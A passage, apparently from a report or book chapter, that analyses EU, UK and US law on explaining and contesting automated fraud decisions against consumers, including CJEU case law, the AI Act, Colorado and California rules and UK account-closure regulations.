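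This remedy went further than the British ones, mainly because the owner also had an unpaid claim. But Kifid did not tell Zevenwouden to contact other firms that might already have seen the listing, and the British ombudsman did not require this of Santander or HSBC either. If another firm has already refused a customer, the customer has to go back to that firm and explain that the accusation was wrong.

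## The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Customers can say little in reply to a suspicion of fraud if they don't know the reason for it, as Mrs A found when nobody told her why she had a fraud marker. Two provisions of the GDPR can help, and the UK kept its own version of both after leaving the EU. Article 22 restricts important decisions that software takes alone, and Article 15 entitles the person affected to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened both provisions in 2023 and 2025, in two cases about credit. A firm that refuses a customer over suspected fraud can still argue on several grounds that the rights don't apply. The EU is also negotiating changes to Article 22, and the UK relaxed its version in February 2026.

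### What the two articles provide

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may take such a decision in only three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
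- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask a firm whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The request is normally free, and the firm usually has a month to answer.

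Firms must also give similar information in advance, which in practice means a paragraph in a privacy notice. Neither article expressly requires a firm that refuses a customer to say at the time that the decision was automated, so the customer may not know to ask about it.

### When the score is the decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The Retail Equation gives a similar answer to shoppers in the United States whose returns are refused.

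OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse in October 2018 and lost in June 2020. She then went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice (CJEU) whether a score could itself be an automated decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the judges worked through three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability about a person.
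2. **It must be solely automated.** SCHUFA's software produced the score, so this condition was met.
3. **It must affect the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The score counted as a decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

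The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. A firm can break it even if the customer never objects.

A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) explains that the first condition was the doubtful one because a score is not obviously a decision. The ruling also makes the agency's duties depend on what its clients do. The same score could be a decision at a bank that rejects everybody below a fixed number but only advice at a bank whose staff study each application, and the agency may not know how each bank uses it. The alternative would have been worse for customers, though, because the agency and the bank could each have sent them to the other, as happened to the man with the three phone cases.

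The law firm Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the judgment extends Article 22 to companies that only supply scores. Many fraud-detection vendors work this way.

### The €10 phone contract

The second case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK. An automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough for it.

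CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company appealed, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, but neither explained why she had been refused.

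CK won in Austria's Federal Administrative Court on 23 October 2019, but the Vienna city authorities responsible for enforcement decided that the company had already done enough, even though it had provided nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the CJEU for guidance. The CJEU decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on 27 February 2025, more than five years after her first victory, and the Vienna court still had to apply that decision to her case.

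The judgment recognises "a genuine right to an explanation". The firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the particular result. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the software used. The complexity of the system does not excuse the firm from explaining it.

The Court derived these requirements from the purpose of the right, which is to let people state their view and contest the decision. They can't do either properly without knowing the reasons. A general account of how credit scoring works would not be enough, nor would an account that contradicts the result. The Court said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the score it had sent CK and the one behind the refusal.

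### Why a formula is not enough

The Vienna court had appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what CK would need in order to check the company's answer. The CJEU did not rule on the list item by item, but its reasoning bears on each entry:

| What the expert wanted CK to receive | What follows from the judgment |
|---|---|
| The personal data used, such as her date of birth and address | She must be able to understand which data the software used, and can obtain the data itself under the general right of access. |
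| The mathematical formula | Sending a complex formula does not satisfy the duty, and the firm does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. |
| The value she received for each factor, and the ranges that earned the same value | It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. |
| Other people's scores from the six months before and after hers | If the company says these are protected, it must show them to the authority or court, which decides what she may see. |

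The Court held that neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation, because neither is concise or intelligible. If a bank sent a refused customer all 500 decision trees in its fraud model, the answer would be complete, but she still could not tell whether her address or her new phone had led to the refusal.

The expert reasonably wanted to use the formula to check whether the company was telling the truth. A short explanation in plain language is easier to use but harder to verify. Under the judgment, the customer gets the plain-language explanation, and an authority or court may have to check it.

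The Court's suggestion about different data is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a bank refuses any payment that scores 70 points or more, and a customer's payment of €1,800 scores 77:

| Detail of the payment | Points | Total without these points |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has never paid this account before | 30 | 47 |
| The amount is far above her usual payments | 25 | 52 |
| She is using a phone registered that day | 22 | 55 |

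Removing any one of the three factors would bring the score below 70, so the bank could truthfully tell her that the payment would have gone through from her usual phone. She would then know what to address without seeing the points or the threshold.

Real fraud models rarely just add up points, but a bank can rerun the model with one detail changed and see whether the result changes. Dozens of changes might have altered the result, though, and a firm could choose to mention the least embarrassing one. If the model relied heavily on the customer's postcode, an explanation that mentioned only her phone would be accurate but misleading. The CJEU said only that a national court could find this type of explanation sufficient for profiling like CK's.

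### Two explanations of the same refusal

Suppose the €1,800 was the deposit on a flat, and the bank's software refused it without any employee being involved. The customer asks why. Both of the following replies are invented. The first is inadequate:

> We declined your payment because our security systems detected unusual activity. These systems use advanced technology to analyse a wide range of factors and protect all our customers. For security reasons we cannot provide further details.

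This could describe any refused payment at any bank. The customer cannot tell which of her data the bank used, whether a person was involved or what she could send to change the result. An adequate reply could be only a little longer:

> On 3 March our software refused your payment of €1,800 to M. Novak. No employee took part in the decision. The software checked the amount, the account you were paying, the phone you used and your payments over the past year. It refused the payment because you had not paid this account before, the amount was more than four times your largest payment in the past year, and you had registered your phone that day. The payment would have gone through from your usual phone. If you still want to make it, you can send us the tenancy agreement or call the number on your card. An employee who can release the payment will review what you send and answer you the same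 day. We have not reported you to any other firm.

The customer can now explain that she is moving house and replaced a broken phone. The offer of a same-day answer goes beyond what the GDPR requires, but a landlord won't usually hold a flat for a month.

A thief who had taken over the account could also learn from this letter that a familiar phone helps. The bank can reduce this risk by sending the letter to contact details it held before the new phone appeared.

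### How trade secrets are weighed

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was trade secrecy. The CJEU accepted that trade secrets can limit what a customer sees, but held that a firm cannot decide alone what to withhold. It must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and may order full or partial disclosure.

Austrian law generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule because the balance between access and secrecy must be struck case by case, so a country can't settle it in advance. The GDPR's preamble also states that protecting trade secrets should not lead a firm to refuse the person all information.

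In the case of the refused deposit, an authority might order the bank to tell the customer that her new phone counted against her, because that fact is very useful to her and has almost no commercial value. It could let the bank keep the exact points and threshold secret, since they would add little to what she needs and would be valuable to a competitor or a fraudster.

This arrangement is fairer than leaving the choice to the firm, but the firm can still refuse until someone takes the dispute to an authority. The customer also has to trust the authority to understand material that she may never see. The Financial Ombudsman Service offers British customers a similar check, much sooner than CK got one.

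### Applying the judgments to a fraud score

The CJEU did not rule on fraud scores in either case, but its reasoning carries over fairly easily because Article 22 does not depend on what the software predicts. A fraud score is also a probability that software calculates from personal data, and a firm may also refuse nearly everyone who scores above a certain number.

The SCHUFA judgment would be especially useful against outside vendors. A shop that uses a "closed box" product never sees the vendor's score, so it cannot explain a refusal that depends on it. This is the gap that concerned the Court. If the shop draws strongly on the score and the refusal is serious enough, the vendor has made a decision under Article 22 and owes the customer an explanation.

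Firms have four main ways to resist, and some are better than others.

A firm may say that a refusal was not *solely* automated because an employee approved it. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the employee's oversight to be meaningful, so the employee must have the authority and competence to change the result. An employee who handles 400 flagged payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If that employee overturns only two of the 400, a court would have good reason to think the software was deciding.

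The SCHUFA judgment helps here too, but it dealt with a score that one company supplied to another. The CJEU has not said whether a bank's internal score can count as a decision before an employee acts on it.

Many refused shoppers would probably fall outside Article 22 on this ground. In the Merchant Risk Council survey, staff declined only 18% of the orders sent to them, far below "almost all cases". Those refusals made up about 3.8% of all orders, so if the survey's averages can be combined, an employee had seen nearly three quarters of all rejected orders. A decision can count as human under Article 22 even if the employee never heard from the customer.

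Such a customer can still use the general right of access. The CJEU treated the profile that Dun & Bradstreet created as CK's personal data, which she could request separately from the explanation. Customers should likewise be able to request a fraud score or flag as their personal data, whoever made the final decision, although the firm may again claim secrecy.

**The effect was too small.** A court would probably not find one shop's refusal to sell headphones significant, because the customer can buy them from another. CK's case offers only limited encouragement, even though it concerned just €10 a month, because nobody asked the CJEU whether the refusal was serious enough, and the Austrian ruling in her favour was already final.

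The price of a purchase is a poor guide to how seriously a refusal affects the customer. Somebody can lose a home because a deposit was refused, and a frozen account can stop them from paying rent, buying food and receiving wages all at once. A customer relying on Article 22 should therefore describe what the refusal prevented them from doing.

The GDPR's preamble mentions "fraud and tax-evasion monitoring" as a purpose for which a law may permit automated decisions, but the preamble is not itself such a law. To rely on this, a firm has to identify an EU or national law that applies to it and contains suitable safeguards. Banks have a legal duty to monitor payments for fraud, but that duty does not obviously authorise them to freeze an account without human review.

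The list of safeguards in Article 22 formally applies only to decisions based on a contract or consent, which could have left people with weaker protection when a firm relies on the exception for decisions authorised by law. The CJEU closed most of that gap in the SCHUFA judgment by holding that the authorising law must also give people at least human intervention, a chance to state their view and a way to challenge the decision. A law that uses this exception to let a bank's software refuse payments must therefore still let customers ask for human review.

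**An explanation would harm an investigation.** Article 23 lets EU and national lawmakers restrict these rights to prevent, investigate or detect crime. The restriction has to be in legislation, so a bank cannot write one into its own terms. It must also respect the essence of the right and be necessary and proportionate. This is the strongest of the four arguments when there is a real investigation. For example, a bank that has reported a customer for suspected money laundering is generally forbidden to tell them.

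Under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, a firm can withhold information if disclosing it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. That exemption covers the right of access but does not remove the safeguards for automated decisions, so a bank might lawfully withhold its reasons and still have to review the case. The customer would have to contest the decision without knowing the reasons for it, but the reviewer could ask a neutral question, such as what the payment was for, and request an invoice.

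### Rulings close to consumer fraud

It is hard to find a court or regulator decision from 2024 to 2026 that directly applies Article 22 and the right to an explanation to a consumer suspected of fraud. Vinted's fine did not turn on Article 22. Three other European rulings come close:

| Ruling | What happened | How it differs from consumer fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal, April 2023 | Uber had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The court found the human involvement little more than symbolic and ordered the company to explain. | The drivers were working through Uber, not buying from it. |
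| Amsterdam District Court, July 2024 | The social network X had restricted the visibility of a user's account. The court treated this as an automated decision with a significant effect, because he used the account professionally. | X did not suspect him of fraud. |
| Hamburg data protection authority, September 2025 | A financial company automatically refused credit cards to customers with good credit records and did not explain the refusals properly. The authority fined it €492,000. | The decisions concerned credit. |

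The Uber ruling is the most useful for a customer accused of fraud. Although it came before the SCHUFA judgment, it shows a court testing a company's claim that staff had reviewed the evidence. The drivers' livelihoods were at stake, which made the effect of Uber's decision easy to prove and the lawsuit worth bringing.

There may be few consumer cases because most refusals involve less money than a lawsuit would cost, and because a bank can end the dispute by unfreezing the account. Customers who can use their money again have little reason to spend five years finding out why the account was frozen.

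### The EU's proposed change to Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. Its new version of Article 22 would keep the three exceptions and the safeguards, but an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

The change concerns the meaning of "necessary" in the contract exception. No employee could check a card payment within a quarter of a second, so automation is necessary for that decision on almost any reading. But an adjuster could read an insurance claim, so on a strict reading the exception would not allow an insurer to refuse the claim by software alone. The Commission's version would remove that obstacle.

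Businesses that support the change argue that the strict reading makes the exception nearly useless, since a person could make almost any decision given enough time. They want to know in advance that they may automate, and customers could still demand human intervention afterwards. Critics answer that the present rule makes firms consider using people before an automated decision harms someone. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban on fully automated decisions.

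The critics' point is weakest for payments, which software has to check anyway. It is much stronger for refused claims and account closures, where removing human reviewers mainly saves money.

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were cautious about the Commission's text. Their first compromise dropped the new Article 22 altogether, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In April 2026, a second compromise brought back part of the idea. It keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions, according to the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A new passage in the preamble would add that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if the decision could also be made without software.

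A preamble guides judges but doesn't bind them as an article does, so this was a weaker version of the Commission's change. That wording may have changed since. The governments had discussed five compromise texts by June, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), and kept revising the package into October.

EU member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February. Negotiations between the Council and Parliament can't begin before then. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

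Parliament's direction is uncertain. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But the campaign group Liberties warned before July that Parliament might be more willing than the governments to reduce people's protections. For now, Article 22 is unchanged and applies as the CJEU has interpreted it.

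In the same package, the Commission wants to let firms reject requests for personal data that they consider abusive, which could affect refused customers just as much. EDRi reports that the governments' first compromise tightened this by requiring firms to demonstrate an abusive intention. Firms receive some requests whose only purpose is to cause expense or force a settlement. A request from a customer with a real grievance may look similar, because somebody who doesn't know what a firm holds has to ask for everything, and may well be preparing a complaint. EDRi wants the law to state that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory.

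Uber drivers used such requests to defend their rights at work. The package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU, according to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026).

### The UK's new rules

The UK has already changed its law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025, and its rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. They replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D:

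| | EU | UK since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions by software alone | Prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applies | Generally allowed if the firm has a lawful basis and provides safeguards |
| Decisions using sensitive data, such as health records | Prohibited with narrow exceptions | Still prohibited with narrow exceptions |
| When a decision counts as solely automated | The GDPR gives no detailed test | When there is no "meaningful human involvement" |
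| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest | The same three, and information about the decision |

A British bank can now rely on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud to justify an automatic freeze, as long as that interest outweighs the harm to the customer and the required safeguards are in place. It no longer has to show that the freeze was necessary for the customer's contract.

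The new Act created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, including preventing and detecting crime, for which a firm does not have to weigh its interests against the customer's. But a firm that relies on one of these interests for a decision may not leave that decision to software alone. To automate a significant fraud decision, it must weigh the interests or find another lawful basis.

Supporters of the new rules can argue that the rules match what firms were already doing and protect customers when they need it, after a decision has gone wrong. The duty to provide information about decisions is also clearer than anything in Article 22. It should make it harder for a firm to refuse somebody by software and say nothing, although the rules don't specify the exact form of the information.

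The argument against the British rules is that customers now carry more of the burden. A prohibition would require the firm to justify using software before it freezes an account, whereas the British rules let it freeze the account first and leave the customer to notice, complain and wait. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, so they could narrow the protection without a new Act of Parliament.

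The two CJEU judgments do not bind British courts, because they came after the UK left the EU's legal system, but judges may consider them. British customers still have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. It is uncertain whether a British court would treat a vendor's fraud score as a decision in itself.

The Information Commissioner's Office promised to rewrite its guidance on automated decisions and profiling because the older guidance explained Article 22. The most important question for fraud cases is how much an employee has to do before their involvement counts as meaningful. The Act only partly settles this, by requiring firms to consider how far profiling produced the decision.

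Since 19 June 2026, British firms have also had to give people a way to complain about the use of their data, such as an electronic form. Firms must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and respond without undue delay, but the Act sets no fixed deadline for the final answer.

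## How newer laws exempt fraud detection

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions have no general exception for fraud checks, but several newer laws do. The EU's AI Act will let applicants demand an explanation when a bank refuses them because of an AI credit score, but not when it refuses them on suspicion of fraud. Colorado's new law on automated decisions excludes fraud prevention, although it is unclear how much the exclusion covers. British banks must now give new customers 90 days' notice and specific reasons before closing an account, unless they suspect a serious crime. California's rules and the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation have narrower exemptions, which mostly let a firm withhold certain details rather than skip the whole procedure.

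### The AI Act's high-risk list

The EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Many of its protections for individuals apply only to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Two entries are closely related to consumer fraud. One covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The other covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

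| What the firm does with AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bank refuses a loan because of a low credit score. | Yes | Annex III lists credit scoring. |
| A bank refuses the same loan because a payslip looks forged. | No | The fraud exception applies. |
| A bank blocks a payment. | No | A payment check is not credit scoring. |
| An insurer sends a motor claim to its investigators. | No | Annex III lists neither motor insurance nor claims handling. |
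| A shop refuses a return. | No | Annex III has no entry for returns. |

The exception removes fewer fraud checks from the list than it appears to, because most would not be on the list anyway. The exception matters most for loans, where a lender may calculate a credit score and a fraud score from the same application form.

The Act's preamble describes a narrower exception, for systems "provided for by Union law" to detect fraud in financial services. A fraud model that a lender built on its own initiative might not fit that description, but a preamble cannot override the wording of the Annex.

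The Act probably doesn't cover simple fraud filters. According to the preamble, software that only carries out rules written by people is not AI, so Bank of America's three-rule filter would probably not have counted as AI.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

A firm that uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about people must tell them so and assign trained staff to oversee the system. If a person asks, Article 86 also requires the firm to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The person has this right only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

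Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that software did not make alone. A refused borrower can use it even if an employee read the score and made the final decision. This would have helped in fraud cases, because employees handle many flagged orders and claims before the firm refuses them. But fraud systems are not on the list, so customers refused this way have to rely on the GDPR's general right of access.

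The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, so someone suspected of fraud keeps whatever rights they already had. But the Act doesn't give anyone, including borrowers who are refused credit, a right to have an employee reconsider their case.

Even the borrower may have to wait, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Omnibus, which is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

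The start date of Article 86 is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that wording, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed sections, so a bank could argue that Article 86 cannot cover any decision before December 2027.

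### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The first version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), exempted anti-fraud technology that did not use facial recognition, unless the technology made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in one. These included decisions that significantly affected someone's access to financial services or insurance. A bank that closed an account because of a fraud score would therefore have had to give its principal reasons, let the customer correct wrong data and offer an appeal.

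Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Under the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a firm has three main duties when an automated tool materially influences a consequential decision:

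- It must give notice that it uses the tool.
- Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language.
- If the customer asks, it must offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, look at the primary evidence, have authority to override the decision and not simply follow the software.

The new law does not treat "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention" as consequential decisions. It drops the earlier condition that kept fraud tools within the law when they affected the outcome.

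On a broad reading, a bank that closes an account because of a fraud score owes the customer none of the three duties. But the exclusion also mentions identity checks, monitoring and "reporting controls required under state or federal law", so it may cover only checks that the law requires. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) describes the tools as excluded only to the extent that they perform compliance functions. On this narrower reading, an identity check would be exempt, but the bank's later decision to close the account might not be.

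Another clause supports the narrower reading. It allows firms to withhold information that would compromise a legally required fraud prevention programme. Firms would seldom need that permission if every fraud decision were already exempt. A bank could answer that the clause is meant for mixed cases, such as a loan refused because of both a credit score and a fraud score.

The difference matters because the proposed notices are much more informative than a typical letter about a closed account. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives "Bank ABC closed your checking account" as an example of how a notice could describe a decision. The bank would also have to give specific reasons, and a reference to its internal policies would not be enough. If a risk score was a principal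 reason, the bank would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. If the bank closed the account over suspected fraud, the customer might receive none of this information.

These details may change before the state adopts final rules, which it must do by 1 January. It planned a revised draft in September and a hearing on 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

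Some customers would gain little even if the fraud exclusion were narrow. The law does not cover shop returns. It covers insurance claims but treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's existing law on algorithms and unfair discrimination. Customers can ask a firm to correct wrong data but not a wrong score. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the firm 60 days to fix the problem. Customers keep any right to sue under other laws.

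Lenders want to narrow the law further. In September 2026 the American Financial Services Association, a trade body for consumer lenders, asked Colorado to treat documented, consistently applied cutoffs as independent of the automated tool. The request, in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), concerned credit decisions. But a fraud filter is also a documented rule that software applies consistently, and Bank of America's customers needed human review because nobody had considered their individual cases.

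### California's narrower exception

The California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026. Firms that already use automated tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they do not cover a flag that an employee properly considers before deciding.

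A firm must tell consumers about the tool before using it, explain on request how it produced their result, and let them opt out. The firm doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to an employee with authority to overturn the decision. The appeal is the obvious choice for a fraud check, because thieves would opt out.

The firm may leave out information that would compromise its ability to resist fraud or investigate security incidents. This exception is more precise than Colorado's. For example, a bank could keep its threshold secret but would still have to give notice and offer the appeal.

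In practice, the rules will help few customers suspected of fraud. They cover financial services, but the privacy statute they were issued under exempts personal information that banks handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. Most of the data used to justify freezing an account would fall under that exemption. The rules also don't cover insurance claims or shop returns.

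### Closing a bank account in the UK

The British government changed the law on account closures because customers often got too little time to find another bank and did not understand why their accounts were being closed. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) requires banks to give at least 90 days' notice for accounts opened on or after 28 April 2026, explain the closure specifically enough for the customer to understand it, and describe how to complain to the bank and the ombudsman. Customers with older accounts are entitled to only two months' notice, and the regulations do not require the bank to give them reasons.

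The bank owes the customer no notice if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone has used, is using or will use the account in connection with a serious crime. The regulations take their definition of serious crime from a list in the Serious Crime Act 2007 that includes ordinary fraud, with no minimum sum, so a false claim for a £40 refund could qualify.

An earlier draft required the bank to have a reasonable *belief* that the crime had occurred. Financial firms objected that this standard would be too hard to meet and did not match other financial crime law, and the Treasury then lowered it, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025). The change is understandable, since a bank might otherwise have to report a customer to the authorities and still keep the account open for three months.

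The regulations still entitle some customers accused of dishonesty to an explanation. If a customer gave wrong information when opening the account, and the bank would have turned them down had it known the truth, it can close the account without waiting 90 days. It must still send a notice with specific reasons without delay. The Treasury therefore recognised that a bank may need to act quickly and still be able to explain itself. However, if the bank suspects that the customer lied deliberately, it could probably use the serious crime exception and send no notice.

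A customer who gets no notice can still complain to the ombudsman, but nobody has to tell them so, because that information would have been in the notice. The regulations also set standards for the reasons banks give when they refuse someone a basic account. They do not cover freezes, because a bank can freeze an account without ending the contract.

### Tipping-off duties

A British bank may be breaking the law if it tells a customer why it froze their account. Bank employees who suspect money laundering, which includes handling the proceeds of fraud, must report it to the authorities. The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 then makes it a crime to tell the customer about the report if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

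The bank may also need the National Crime Agency's consent before it lets the money move. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it does, the bank generally has to wait another 31 days, and a court can extend this in stages by up to 186 days. An innocent customer could go without the money for more than seven months while the bank is forbidden to say why.

American banks may not tell anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it as suspicious, and EU law has a similar ban. These rules protect investigations and can also protect victims, because a suspect who learns of a report may move the stolen money before the police can recover it.

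The bans apply to disclosing the report or the investigation, so they give a bank that has made no report and knows of no investigation nothing to hide. They generally do not apply to shops, so The Retail Equation's clients could not use them to justify an unexplained refusal. They also do not stop a second employee from looking at the evidence.

If banks explained every closure except those of customers they had reported, however, customers could infer from silence that they had been reported. The new British rules partly create this problem, because a new customer whose account is closed without notice or reasons can guess that the bank suspects a crime. The guess is less certain because the bank may also stay silent on other grounds, such as being unable to complete identity checks.

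### Blocked payments in the EU

Under the EU's existing payments directive, a bank that refuses a payment must tell the customer. If possible, it must also give its reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake, unless another law forbids this. A bank that blocks a card over suspected fraud must tell the customer and explain why, unless doing so would compromise justified security measures or break the law. It must unblock the card once the reasons for the block no longer exist. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a Payment Services Regulation kept these duties.

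Negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments have since agreed on the Regulation, according to the Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt, in *The PSR and PSD3 move forward*, report that the final compromise text appeared in April 2026, but the Regulation is not yet in force. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expected publication in the second half of 2026 and compliance by the first half of 2028.

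Two parts of the deal could help someone contest a blocked payment. Fintech News reports that customers will have access to human support, and that payment firms will have to take part in out-of-court dispute resolution if a consumer chooses it. Human support may not include a human review of the decision to block the payment. The dispute procedure is more promising because it involves someone outside the bank.

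The Regulation also makes it easier for payment firms to share data about suspected fraud. Under the Commission's proposal, a firm could share a payee's account number once at least two of its customers had reported fraudulent transfers to that account. The proposal barred firms from using this data to close the payee's account or refuse them as a new customer, whereas a Cifas marker can contribute to both.

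That restriction would limit the harm from a mistake, but it would leave a bank with a warning it could not fully act on. Negotiators have revised the text since 2023. Arnal (2026), in *Sharing Fraud Intelligence under the Payment Services Regulation*, considers the revised text a significant improvement because it gives firms a clearer legal basis for sharing, but warns that this certainty also makes the arrangements rigid.

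### What each law removes

The table describes a customer whom a firm suspects of fraud and who would otherwise be covered by the law in question.

| Law | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Removed | Article 86 removed | Staff oversight of the system removed; no individual review for anyone | Rights under other laws remain |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Removed on the broad reading | Removed on the broad reading; otherwise limited | Removed on the broad reading | Rights under other laws remain |
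| California | Remains | Firm may withhold details that would help fraudsters | Appeal remains if the firm chose it instead of an opt-out | Rights under other laws remain |
| UK account closures | Removed if the bank suspects serious crime | Removed with the notice | Not part of these rules | Ombudsman remains |
| EU payments law | Remains, with security and legal exceptions | Same exceptions | Human support planned, but not necessarily review | Outside dispute resolution planned |

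### Whether fraud needs an exemption

Some protections that suit a refused loan would be dangerous in a fraud case. Colorado's draft rules, for instance, would suspend an adverse decision where possible until a person had reviewed it. If a bank had stopped a transfer to a thief, suspending that decision would mean sending the money. Advance notice can cause similar harm, because a criminal with 90 days' warning has time to empty an account holding victims' savings.

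The lenders' main concern is secrecy. AFSA argues that detailed disclosures would give criminals a "working blueprint" for reverse engineering a model, and that a service that hands over the data behind a decision would attract identity thieves. These are reasonable objections to publishing scores, inputs and cutoffs. But AFSA accepts that customers should get a meaningful explanation in plain language, and it recommends the federal standard for refused credit, which requires lenders to give specific principal reasons. Its argument therefore supports an exception like California's better than one that removes the whole procedure.

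The main objection to a complete exemption is that it removes protection where the accusation is most serious. An applicant rejected for low income learns the reason and can apply again after a pay rise. If the lender wrongly suspects an applicant of forging a payslip, that applicant may get no reason, even though other banks could learn of the suspicion and the applicant could lose a job because of it. This applicant also has a stronger reply, because an employer could confirm in a single phone call that the payslip is genuine.

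Supporters of the exemptions can fairly argue that older laws still protect these customers in Europe, where the GDPR applies and British customers can go to the ombudsman. The argument is weaker in the United States, where federal law protects a customer who disputes a withdrawal but gives no general right to reasons when a bank closes an account or a shop refuses a return.

A broad exemption also gives firms an incentive to describe decisions as fraud prevention. A British bank that wants to drop a customer who is expensive to serve, for example, must give 90 days' notice and an explanation. If it records grounds to suspect a crime, it can close the account the same day without sending notice or an explanation. The bank would need real grounds, but the ombudsman could ask to see them only if the customer realized there was something to complain about.

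## Designing a fraud system that people can challenge

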